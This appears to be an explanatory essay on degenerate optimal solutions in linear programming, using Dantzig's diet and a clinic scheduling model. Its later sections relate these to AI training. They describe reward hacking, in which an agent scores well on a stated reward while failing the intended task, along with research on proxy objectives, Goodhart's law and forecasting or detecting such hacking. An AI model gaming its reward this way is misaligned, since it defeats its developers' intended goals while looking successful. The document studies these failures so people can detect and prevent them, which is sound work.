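# Detecting degenerate optimal solutions as a check on AI objective specification

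## What is a degenerate optimal solution?

A degenerate optimal solution, or degenerate solution for short, is an absurd plan that scores best on a stated objective but defeats the purpose behind it. Such plans can arise in mathematical optimization, which airlines use to assign crews and factories use to schedule production. People write down a set of rules and an objective, which is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and a computer searches for the plan that scores best while satisfying the rules. Operations researchers, who build these models, usually take a degenerate solution as a sign that the objective, a rule or the data is wrong. Developers of AI systems also write down a quantity and let a computer search for behavior that raises it, so examining the optimal solution closely might expose a badly chosen goal before anyone trains a system on it.

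### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig, the mathematician who in 1947 devised the simplex method for solving such problems, got several degenerate solutions when he tried to optimize his own diet. He told the story in a 1990 essay, *The Diet Problem*, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. A diet problem had already been the method's first large test. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had estimated the cost of the cheapest adequate diet from the prices of 77 foods and nine dietary requirements. Two years later, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days applying the simplex method to Stigler's data. They arrived at $39.69 a year, 24 cents below his figure.

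In the early 1950s, Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to use RAND's IBM 701 computer to choose his meals. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy, because they solved models to produce schedules for other people to follow. Dantzig no longer cared about cost but wanted to avoid hunger, so he set out to maximize the feeling of being full on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it, and entered data on more than 500 foods.

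The first menu was a bit strange but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig traced the vinegar to his data source, which listed it as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so every ounce counted toward fullness as if it were solid food. He decided vinegar was not a food and removed it.

The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit out the brine. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day. By his account, this is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming. Such bounds are now routine. The NEOS Guide, an online optimization reference, includes a maximum number of servings for each food in its standard version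 of the diet problem, and still warns that the result may be unpalatable.

The computer's next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig's wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital after eating that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls, finely milled. He added a bound on bran. The menu that followed was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran, apparently because the two have similar nutrients. Dantzig did not correct the model again. Anne took the good ideas from the computer's menus and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

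This story was recalled nearly forty years later and may be embellished. The textbook section *Optimized Diet* gives the amount of vinegar as several liters instead of 500 gallons, and says only that the story might be true. The exact quantities matter little, because the mistakes are easy to reproduce. The molasses deserves the most attention, because it shows that limiting bran did not fix whatever made two pounds of bran a bad idea. Molasses, the next food of similar composition, took its place.

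### Objectives, constraints and corners

Dantzig's menu problem was a linear program. A memoir of Dantzig from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes linear programming as the optimization of a linear function subject to finitely many linear constraints. The variables are the amounts to choose, such as pounds of bran. "Linear" means that each further unit of a variable adds the same amount as the one before. In Dantzig's model, the two-hundredth bouillon cube contributed as much fullness as the first. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, such as the calorie limit. The feasible set contains the plans that meet every constraint, and an optimum is a feasible plan that no other feasible plan beats on the objective.

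Two variables are enough to see how this works. Suppose a clinic has 40 doctor-hours to fill. A short appointment takes 0.25 hours and a long one takes 0.75 hours. Write x for the number of short appointments and y for the number of long ones. The manager wants the clinic to see as many patients as possible, which gives the following linear program:

maximize x + y
subject to 0.25x + 0.75y ≤ 40, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

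On a graph, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (x, y) = (0, 0), (160, 0) and (0, 53⅓). (A linear program allows fractions unless a constraint rules them out.) These corners score 0, 160 and 53⅓, so the optimum is 160 short appointments and no long ones. A long appointment takes as much time as three short ones but counts as only one patient, so booking one in place of three short ones lowers the score by two. The clinic presumably offers long appointments because some people's problems take 45 minutes to deal with. This optimal plan is degenerate because none of those people gets a long appointment.

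The lecture notes *LP Formulation and Geometry* use a sliding line to explain why the optimum sits at a corner. All the plans that serve 100 patients lie on the line x + y = 100, and all those that serve 120 lie on a parallel line farther out. Because the triangle has straight sides, a line moving outward last touches it at either a single corner or a whole side, which includes the corners at its ends. If each long appointment counted as three patients, a whole side would tie for best, because every plan that fills the 40 hours would score 160.

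A plan on the sloping side with 100 short appointments and 20 long ones uses all 40 hours and serves 120 patients. It is a mixture of two corners, with weight ⅝ on the all-short plan and ⅜ on the all-long plan. Because the objective is linear, the plan's score is the same mixture of the corner scores: ⅝ × 160 + ⅜ × 53⅓ = 120. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no mixture can beat the better corner. The same argument covers plans inside the triangle, which are mixtures of all three corners.

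A problem has no optimal plan if its constraints contradict one another, so that no plan is feasible, or if they let the score grow without limit. Dantzig's computer returned a finite amount of vinegar, 500 gallons, so some constraint, probably the calorie limit, must have capped it.

In a problem with n variables, a corner is a feasible point at which n independent constraints hold exactly. At the clinic's optimum, the two constraints are that all the hours are used and that y is zero. Stigler's problem had 77 variables, so a corner needs 77 exact constraints. At most nine of these can be dietary requirements, so at least 68 must hold a food at zero. A corner diet therefore contains at most nine of the 77 foods. The simplex method moves from one corner to a better neighboring one until no neighbor is better, so it always returns a sparse plan of this kind. Sparseness alone is therefore weak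 evidence of a mistake, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that optimizers often push variables the objective ignores to extreme values.

### The technical meaning of "degenerate"

Linear programming uses "degenerate" in a separate sense, unrelated to absurdity. *The Geometry of Linear Programming*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, defines a vertex (a corner) as degenerate if more constraints hold exactly there than there are variables. In the slides' two-variable example, the optimum is (3, 4), where three boundary lines meet: x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4 and x₁ + x₂ = 7. Any two of these lines would determine the point, so the third is redundant there. The plan itself would not look odd to anyone.

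The clinic's optimum is the reverse case. Two constraints meet at x = 160, y = 0, and there are two variables, so the vertex is not degenerate, but the plan is plainly unacceptable. Adding a rule that the booking system can hold at most 160 appointments makes the vertex degenerate, because three lines now meet there, but leaves the plan unchanged. Degenerate vertices matter mainly to people who write optimization software or interpret its output. The simplex method can cycle among different descriptions of the same vertex, and a constraint there can have more than one shadow price, which is the change in the best attainable score when the constraint loosens by one unit. Whether a solution is degenerate, unlike whether a vertex is, depends on what people want, so counting constraints cannot detect it.

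### Possible causes

A misspecification is a mismatch between the stated problem and what its owners want. It can enter a model in several ways, and the clinic example is small enough to show the effect of each.

| Cause | In the clinic model | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted attribute | Nothing in the model concerns what patients need | 160 short, 0 long |
| Missing constraint | No rule that y ≥ 0 | None: the score grows without limit |
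| Wrong weight | A long appointment counts as four patients | 0 short, 53⅓ long |
| Wrong sign | The computer minimizes x + y | 0 short, 0 long |
| Wrong data | A long appointment takes 0.075 hours, not 0.75 | 0 short, 533⅓ long |

The strangest behavior comes from leaving out the constraint y ≥ 0. The computer can then "book" minus 100 long appointments, which adds 75 hours to the clinic's available time. That makes room for 460 short appointments and gives a total score of 360, and booking minus 200 long appointments scores even higher. Nobody would think to tell a human receptionist that the number of appointments cannot be negative. *Optimized Diet* makes the same point about carrots, since a negative amount of carrot would seem to save money.

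An omitted attribute is something people care about that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. The omission can be deliberate. Stigler knew that professional dieticians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive as his because the dieticians considered taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He left these out to separate the cost of physical need from the cost of culture, and wrote that nobody recommended his diets to anyone. Such an omission does no harm as long as nobody has to use the solution.

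Dantzig did intend to eat the diet his model produced. Vinegar appeared in it because of wrong data. Bouillon cubes appeared because of a missing constraint, a limit on salt that the doctor had thought too obvious to state. Bran and molasses fit best under omitted attributes, since the model contained nothing about how much of such foods a person can eat in a day, and capping one food could not add that information. A wrong weight arguably contributed to all of these results, because dry weight is only a rough measure of how full a person feels and favors concentrated foods such as bouillon cubes. Of the five causes, only the wrong sign is absent from his story.

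These categories overlap. In a worked problem in *Optimized Diet*, a restaurant must add vegetables to its dishes to meet vitamin and fiber rules at the lowest cost. The cheapest addition costs 7 cents a dish: 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber. The cucumber comes from old cellar stock that is probably unsaleable. One could treat this as a missing constraint and cap the cucumber, as the book suggests, or equally say that the model omits taste and add a penalty for dishes that diners will send back. The choice matters because a cap on one ingredient does not add the missing attribute to the model, as Dantzig found with the molasses.

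### Formulation errors and goal errors

Another way to sort mistakes is by where the mismatch lies. There is usually a written description of the problem, such as a manager's memo, a client's brief or a textbook paragraph, between what people want and what the computer solves. A formulation error is a mismatch between the mathematical model and that description, while a goal error is one between the description and what people want.

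Suppose the clinic manager writes a memo asking for a schedule that fits as many patients as possible into 40 doctor-hours. If an analyst types 0.075 instead of 0.75, that is a formulation error, and a colleague can find it by checking the model line by line against the memo. If the analyst types everything correctly, the computer produces a schedule of 160 short appointments, and the colleague will find no error this way because the model matches the memo. The mistake is in the memo, and to discover it someone has to compare the schedule with the clinic's purpose, using knowledge that the memo does not contain.

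Whether an error lies in the formulation or in the goal depends on what counts as the description. If Dantzig set out to find a diet that made him feel full, dry weight was a poor translation of that aim, and the error was in the formulation. If he set out to maximize dry weight, the model matched the description and the goal was wrong. The salt error was more clearly in the description. The nutritional requirements he worked from had no upper limit on salt, so a model that matched them perfectly would still have allowed the 200 cubes.

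Management scholars have an older term close to goal error, the "error of the third kind". *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) defines it as the chance that someone has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. The name extends the two standard errors in statistics, the false alarm and the missed effect. A later article for managers, *Management of Type III Error in Problem Identification*, describes the error as often ignored and its sources as hard to identify. The term is broader than goal error, since an analyst who mistypes a number has also, in a sense, solved the wrong problem. The narrower distinction between formulation error and goal error is more useful for designing a check, because comparing the model with the text can catch a formulation error but cannot catch a goal error.

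### The corresponding terms in AI training

Much of AI training has the same structure. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, a reward function scores its behavior, and training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that the score tends to rise. The reward function corresponds to the objective, the policies the agent could follow make up the feasible set, and the policy with the highest expected total reward is the optimum. Reward hacking, or scoring well on the stated reward while failing the intended task, corresponds to a degenerate solution. For example, an agent that schedules the clinic's appointments and earns one point per patient seen would score highest by never booking a long appointment.

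The reward function may be a handwritten formula or a trained model, called a learned reward. It may also rely on a grader, which is a program or model that decides whether the agent has completed its task. Both kinds of error can occur in a reward function too. A bug that awards two points for one patient is a formulation error, while a reward that correctly counts patients, as the memo asked, still has the memo's goal error.

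The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, Dantzig could read every constraint in his model because he had written them all, whereas an agent's feasible set includes every action its environment permits, and its developers may never have thought of some of them. Second, the simplex method finds an exact optimum where one exists, but training usually doesn't guarantee one, so an agent may fall well short of the policy that maximizes its reward.

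## When does a gap in the objective produce an extreme solution?

Inspecting an optimum can expose a wrong objective only if the error makes the optimum look wrong. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment on Edge.org, Russell (2014) gave a reason to expect that it often will. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable, as it was for King Midas.

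The word "often" allows for exceptions. We can find some by adding a third variable to the clinic example from the previous section, which has x short and y long appointments. The new variable, z, is the number of follow-up phone calls, which the objective x + y ignores.

If doctors make the calls, at 0.1 hours each, the constraint becomes 0.25x + 0.75y + 0.1z ≤ 40. Five calls take as much time as two short appointments, so the optimum contains no calls, as Russell's claim would suggest. If a nurse with ten free hours makes the calls instead, any number from 0 to 100 gives the same score of 160, and the number reported depends on the software. The simplex method returns a corner, so it reports 0 or 100. An interior-point method approaches the optimum through the inside of the feasible set, so it would report about 50, which would not look suspicious.

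An omitted attribute can also improve along with the objective. If the doctors check every patient's blood pressure, the plan with the most patients also has the most checks. Russell's claim is reliable when the omitted attribute competes with the objective for something scarce, and much less so otherwise.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about the competitive case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the owner's utility U(s) rises strictly with each of them. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises strictly with each attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute has a lower bound. The owner cannot write down all of U, so the optimizer receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes.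 The optimizer then changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy score approaches its highest attainable value.

Their first result is that if this process settles on a state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the optimizer could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. Russell claims only that this often happens, and the stronger result depends on the assumption about C. The nurse's phone calls violate that assumption, because making fewer of them frees no doctor time.

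Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is. The theorem requires that, for any utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, continued optimization of any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

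The proof again reallocates resources. It starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all states with utility of at least u, which exists because of boundedness. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy gives a feasible state with a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u. An optimizer that keeps improving must eventually exceed the old score too, and utility is then below u. The condition is also necessary, because when it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy score always rises while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

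They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system whose designer cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that the lowest value of each is zero, that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and that the proxy objective is A + B:

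| | A | B | C | D | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Optimum of the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, but the harm it does later exceeds that initial benefit. The final loss is modest because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero; their minimum would have to be much lower to leave someone "arbitrarily worse off". A report on revenue and engagement alone would show steady progress. Detecting the extreme values in the last row requires measuring diversity and well-being, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe well-being as extremely challenging to measure.

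### Updating the objective

The theorem assumes a fixed proxy. An owner who can revise the proxy can do better, but the ability to revise it doesn't guarantee this. In the worst case, an optimizer might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and then the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for increasing the proxy.

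They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from spending one more unit of the resource on it. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, an efficient optimizer raises true utility, at least for small changes. Here A + B is a good proxy until all four attributes reach 5. The owner has to step in at that point, so the optimizer must work slowly enough to allow it.

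Another remedy is to freeze the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This doesn't help in the example, because holding C and D at 7 leaves no resources to raise A and B. Combining the two remedies works better. The owner lets the optimizer trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, freezes the rest, and repeats. Trading A against C brings both to 5 and utility to 18, and then trading B against D brings utility to 20, the highest attainable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the owner's optimum if the utility function U is concave and the constraint function C is convex.

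This requires the owner to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those outside the current proxy. That is plausible for attributes people left out because they were hard to put into a formula, but much less so for attributes nobody thought of.

### Wrong weights

An objective can include every attribute people care about and still lead to a very bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to this case and gives conditions under which a catastrophic proxy can exist.

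A small error in a weight can change the optimal plan more than a large one if it crosses a tipping point. For the clinic, that point is counting a long appointment as three patients. Raising the weight from 1 to 2.9 leaves the optimum at 160 short appointments, but raising it from 2.9 to 3.1 changes the optimum to 53⅓ long appointments and no short ones.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of the second kind in reinforcement learning. An agent receives a reward of M each time it visits a terminal goal, but must then spend a very long time in a state with little reward. A faulty reward function also gives M/20 for each step at an instrumental goal, which is only a means to the terminal goal and should have no reward of its own. If the long stay lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the terminal goal yields about M/1,000 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal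 yields fifty times as much. The best policy under the faulty reward function is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which is easy to notice.

### Aiming for an ordinary value

If maximizing drives things to extremes, asking for a moderate amount might seem safer. Suppose the clinic's manager wants 15 patients a day, and rewards the booking system with −(v − 15)², where v is the number who turn up. Seeing 150 patients would now score terribly. But v is partly random, and the expected reward splits into two parts:

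E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

This follows from E[v²] = Var(v) + (E[v])². The first term is the variance, and the system can keep increasing its reward by reducing the variance to a level no normal clinic would reach. The second term is the squared bias, the penalty for missing 15 on average, which an ordinary schedule can bring to zero.

If the clinic books 20 patients, each with an independent 75% chance of turning up, the average attendance is exactly 15, the variance is 3.75, and the expected reward is −3.75. If it instead books 15 people who each have a 99% chance, the average drops to 14.85, but the variance is only about 0.15 and the expected reward rises to −0.17. So the clinic earns a higher expected reward by turning away anyone with an unreliable bus or an unpredictable job. A more capable system could reduce the variance further by controlling its causes, for instance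 by keeping spare patients in the waiting room all day.

The size of this effect depends on what the system can control, and the argument does not apply in a world without randomness. The effect matters for inspection because the extreme quantity does not appear in any single day's schedule. A reviewer looking at one day would see about 15 patients, as requested. To find anything odd, they would have to compare many days or look at who never gets an appointment.

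### A gap that leaves no mark

Suppose the manager requires at least 20 long appointments after noticing that the original optimum has none. The new optimum has 100 short appointments and 20 long ones, scores 120, and looks like a sensible schedule.

Long appointments are still at their lower bound, as the first theorem predicts, but the bound is now 20, which nobody finds absurd. If the patients need 40, the schedule is still badly wrong but no longer looks wrong. Adding a reasonable minimum has reduced the error, but it has also removed the extreme value that would have revealed it.

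The plan also does not show who gets the appointments. If 30 people ask for a long appointment and ten of them are urgent cases, there are about 30 million ways to choose the 20 who get one. Some include all ten urgent cases, one includes none of them, and every one scores 120. If the receptionist chooses at random, three or four urgent patients will miss out on an average day. The objective omits urgency, but an urgent patient takes no more doctor time than anyone else in the same kind of slot. Choosing urgent patients therefore does not lower the score, and maximizing the score does not push the number chosen to an extreme. As a result, the numbers 100 and 20 do not reveal the omission.

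Something similar happens in real appointment scheduling. Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* describes software that predicts which patients are likely to miss appointments and puts them in overbooked slots. The objective is a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the provider's overtime and idle time. If the patients with the highest predicted risk belong to the same demographic group, that group gets a disproportionate share of the overbooked slots and tends to wait longer. The total looks excellent, and the disparity appears only when someone calculates waiting times for each group. According to *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems*, a summary from INFORMS, a professional society of operations researchers, Samorani and four colleagues found that clinics could create parity by targeting the waiting time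 of the group expected to wait longest.

### Goodhart's law

What happened to the recommendation system is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in the 1970s, while discussing monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with this version and Marilyn Strathern with spreading it.

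The saying known as Goodhart's law does not specify how much harm to expect. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization of the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and prove that the outcome depends on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how likely very large values are.

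Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, which can't be distinguished from the strong form by a high score alone. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1, the goal averages about 0.8m among plans that score above a high threshold m. This average keeps rising with m, even though score and goal become almost uncorrelated among those plans. In their strong example, the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The goal averages 1 over all plans, but with one choice of parameters it averages only about 0.0004 among plans scoring above 50, and about 0.0001 among those scoring above 100.

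Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the geometry of linear programming to explain why optimization can first help and then harm. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so finding the best policy is a linear program, and the corners of its feasible region are policies without randomness. True reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments.

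In the clinic example, suppose an optimizer starts from an empty schedule and always moves in the direction that raises x + y fastest. It adds short and long appointments in equal numbers until the hours run out, at 40 of each. It can then raise x + y only by moving along the edge of the feasible set, replacing each long appointment with three short ones, until it reaches 160 short appointments. If a long appointment is worth four short ones, the true value rises to 200 when the hours run out and then falls to 160. If it is worth only two, the true value is 120 at that point and keeps rising to 160.

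Karwowski and colleagues prove that an optimizer can avoid the fall in true reward if it is given an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treating each as a vector of weights. For the clinic, the critical angle is 26.6 degrees, the angle between the weights (1, 1) and (1, 3). A manager who is sure that the true angle is smaller can let the optimizer continue to the corner. Otherwise, the manager should stop it at 40 and 40, which loses a quarter of the attainable value if a long appointment turns out to be worth two short ones. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of reward on average, depending on the environment.

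### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell whether the strong form of Goodhart's law applies to general-purpose AI, or when it will take hold. Nobody can express the true goal mathematically, they argue, so nobody knows how the discrepancy between that goal and the specified objective is distributed. They consider the strong form a plausible default and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

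If "locate" means finding the exact point with no information about the goal, this seems right. Karwowski and colleagues' rule does not refute it, since the rule requires a bound on the error and loses its guarantee if the bound is wrong. But partial information can be enough. The clinic manager can judge whether a long appointment is worth more than three short ones without a complete theory of patient welfare. The claim about the default is also weaker than the rest, because the results behind it cover particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Their remedy also conflicts with their own premise, because it is hard to say whether a given limit comes before the turning point if the turning point is unknown.

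Researchers can already forecast reward hacking when the loophole is known. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the first training step at which at least half of a coding model's attempts exploit a loophole. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model, then applied it to eight unseen training setups for a larger one. The typical error in the predicted median was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same setup. However, the simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector for the hack, so it cannot forecast hacking through a loophole that nobody has found.

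Warnings may also be possible during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a probe-based measure that crossed its warning threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The proxy score is a poor warning, because *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true performance may start to fall while the score is still improving. That paper recommends using a protected source of evidence about task quality to decide when to stop.

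Inspecting an optimum before anyone acts on it avoids part of this difficulty, because the solver can go far past the turning point without hurting anyone. The manager only has to see that a schedule of 160 short appointments is unacceptable, even without knowing that the true value peaked at 40 and 40.

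## What can a reviewer learn by reading the optimal solution?

A clinic manager who rejects a schedule of 160 short appointments on sight is testing the model's face validity. The encyclopedia entry *Validation* (Gass and Harris, 2001) describes this test as checking the assumptions and data for logical consistency and having experts who know the situation review the results. Operations researchers use face validity alongside several other tests that catch different mistakes.

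### Kinds of validation

Landry, Malouin and Oral (1983), in *Model validation in operations research*, matched a kind of validation to each stage of a modeling project. Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen summarize the scheme in *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*. Conceptual validation checks whether the analyst has the right view of the problem, such as whether the clinic should be counting patients at all. Logical validation checks the step from that view to the mathematics and the computer code, where someone might type 0.075 for 0.75. Experimental validation checks the solution method, including how far the answer moves when the inputs change. Operational validation checks the quality of the recommendations and whether the intended user can apply them. Data validation, the fifth kind, checks whether the numbers are accurate and complete.

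Gass (1983), in *Decision-Aiding Models*, wrote about models used to advise on public policy and grouped the tests differently. According to Lane's (1995) account of the grouping in *The Folding Star*, a model has technical validity if its structure, data and code are sound and it predicts data collected later. It has operational validity if its recommendations still hold when the inputs change and the real system responds as the model indicated. Gass also wanted models to be easy to update and review.

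Many operations researchers regard prediction as the ultimate test of a model, but they can rarely apply it to a plan that nobody has tried. The US General Accounting Office met this problem when it reviewed large energy and welfare models in the 1970s. GAO's *Guidelines for Model Evaluation* (1979) point out that no real data exist about alternatives that nobody has implemented, so evaluators of a proposed system have to rely on whether the model seems reasonable to people who know the subject. One item on GAO's checklist is whether any trial solution contradicts the decision maker's expectations and, if so, how anyone can justify using the model. *The Nature and Validity of Operations-Research Studies, with Emphasis on Force Composition*, a 1960 article about selecting weapon systems, similarly argues that analysts can test parts of such a study but need judgment to assess its general recommendations,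 which they can't test.

### How to inspect a solution

A reviewer starts with what the solver reports. McCarl's teaching notes, *Fixing Misbehaving Models* (2013), list three common disappointments: the model is infeasible, it is unbounded, or the solver reports an optimum that makes no sense. In an earlier article, McCarl observed that 40 years of literature on applications and solution methods had included few studies of how to repair such models.

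Suppose the clinic manager demands at least 60 long appointments. At 0.75 hours each, these need 45 doctor-hours, but the clinic has 40, so no plan is feasible. Software can narrow the search for the mistake. LINDO's *DEBUG Command*, a page from a solver's manual, shows a tool that picks out the faulty constraint in a small infeasible model. But the software cannot determine whether the manager's 60, the 0.75 hours or the 40 hours is wrong, so someone who knows the clinic has to decide.

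An unbounded problem has no optimum to read, so the analyst has to create one. GAMS's *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020) recommends adding very large bounds, solving again and looking for excessive values. If the clinic model lacks the rule y ≥ 0, the analyst can require y ≥ −1,000,000. The solver then returns −1,000,000 long appointments and 3,000,160 short ones, which shows that the model is missing a lower limit on long appointments.

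Once there is a finite plan, it helps to restate it in units that people use at work. For example, fitting 533⅓ long appointments into 40 hours leaves four and a half minutes for each, which any receptionist knows is too short. The total alone may look merely ambitious. The reviewer can then look for the following signs.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No feasible plan | Conflicting rules or a wrong number | Nobody could meet all the demands |
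| Unlimited score | A missing bound or a reversed sign | Almost none, since real resources run out |
| A plan that does nothing | A reversed sign, or no rule requiring any service | The activity costs more than it is worth |
| An activity at zero | A missing benefit or an overstated cost | Other activities are better |
| An activity at its limit | A missing cost or an overstated benefit | The activity is a bargain and the limit is real |
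| Everything in one option | An omitted attribute or a missing limit | The model has only one scarce resource |

An unlimited score is close to proof of a mistake, but variables at zero or at their limits are much weaker evidence, because the optimum of a linear program usually sits at a corner. Doctor-hours are the only limited resource in the clinic model, so the optimum spends them all on one kind of appointment unless there is an exact tie. If a long appointment really were worth four short ones, the optimum would contain only long ones. The manager might reject that too, and the mistake would then be that the model doesn't limit long appointments to the number of patients who need them.

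The reviewer can trace an oddity to its source by working out what the activity earns per unit of the scarce resource, what stops it from growing further, and where those numbers came from. Short appointments earn four points per doctor-hour and long ones earn 1⅓, so the solver fills the schedule with short ones until the hours run out. If the 40 hours and both durations are correct, the remaining possible causes are the weights and anything the model leaves out. With the mistyped duration, long appointments earn 13⅓ points per doctor-hour. A long appointment cannot be quicker than a short one, so the reviewer should check the data first.

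Reading the optimal solution reveals mistakes that make an activity look too good much more easily than mistakes that make it look too bad. If the analyst mistakenly enters 7.5 hours for a long appointment, the optimum is still 160 short appointments and no long ones, the same as with the correct figure. Dantzig noticed the wrong water content of vinegar because the error put vinegar on his menu. If his data had listed some nourishing food as pure water, that food would have stayed off the menu and he would have had no reason to look it up.

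### Errors in portfolio optimization

Investors have met the same problem in mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The method divides money among assets to get a high expected return with little variance. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, wrote that its major problem is its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. He warned that without constraints it can do worse than dividing the money equally.

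A small example shows how. Suppose two funds have the same expected return, a standard deviation of 20% a year and a correlation of 0.95. The investor maximizes expected return minus 1.5 times the variance. With correct inputs, the optimum is half in each fund. If an analyst overestimates the first fund's return by one percentage point, its optimal share becomes

0.5 + 0.01 / (4 × 1.5 × 0.04 × 0.05) ≈ 1.33

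where 0.04 is the variance of each fund and 0.05 is one minus the correlation. The investor should supposedly put 133% of the money into the first fund and pay for it by selling the second short, which means borrowing its shares and selling them. The funds are so similar that the computer sees almost no risk in swapping one for the other, and a tiny apparent advantage justifies an enormous trade. It predicts a gain of about 0.4 percentage points on the investor's objective, compared with an even split. The actual result is a loss of about 0.4.

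The strange portfolio reveals a data error here, while the objective is exactly what the investor wants. The loss is also small for such a strange portfolio, since the portfolio's standard deviation rises only from 19.7% to 20.4%. Experts disagree about how much such errors matter in practice. Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that talk of "error maximization" was hype, and Michaud's *Comment on* Kritzman (2019) defends the original charge. Michaud runs an investment firm, so he isn't neutral. But Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe (2022) also treat the method's extreme sensitivity to errors in expected returns as well known. As a remedy, they study robust optimization, which plans for a range of possible inputs.

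A ban on short sales would cap the first fund at 100%. The portfolio would then look less bizarre, but the forecast would still be wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

Random errors can mislead a reviewer even if they favor no option. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

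Suppose the clinic is choosing between two booking templates, each of which would serve 100 patients a week. A trial of each is equally likely to give an estimate of 90 or 110, so each estimate is right on average. The manager picks the template with the higher estimate. If the trials are independent, both estimates are 90 a quarter of the time, and otherwise the higher estimate is 110. The chosen template's estimate therefore averages ¼ × 90 + ¾ × 110 = 105, five more patients a week than the template will serve.

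The proof of the general result compares the winner, which is the option with the highest estimate, with the best option, which has the highest true value. The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's, and its estimate is no lower. So the winner's estimate minus its true value is at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's difference averages zero, so the winner's must average zero or more.

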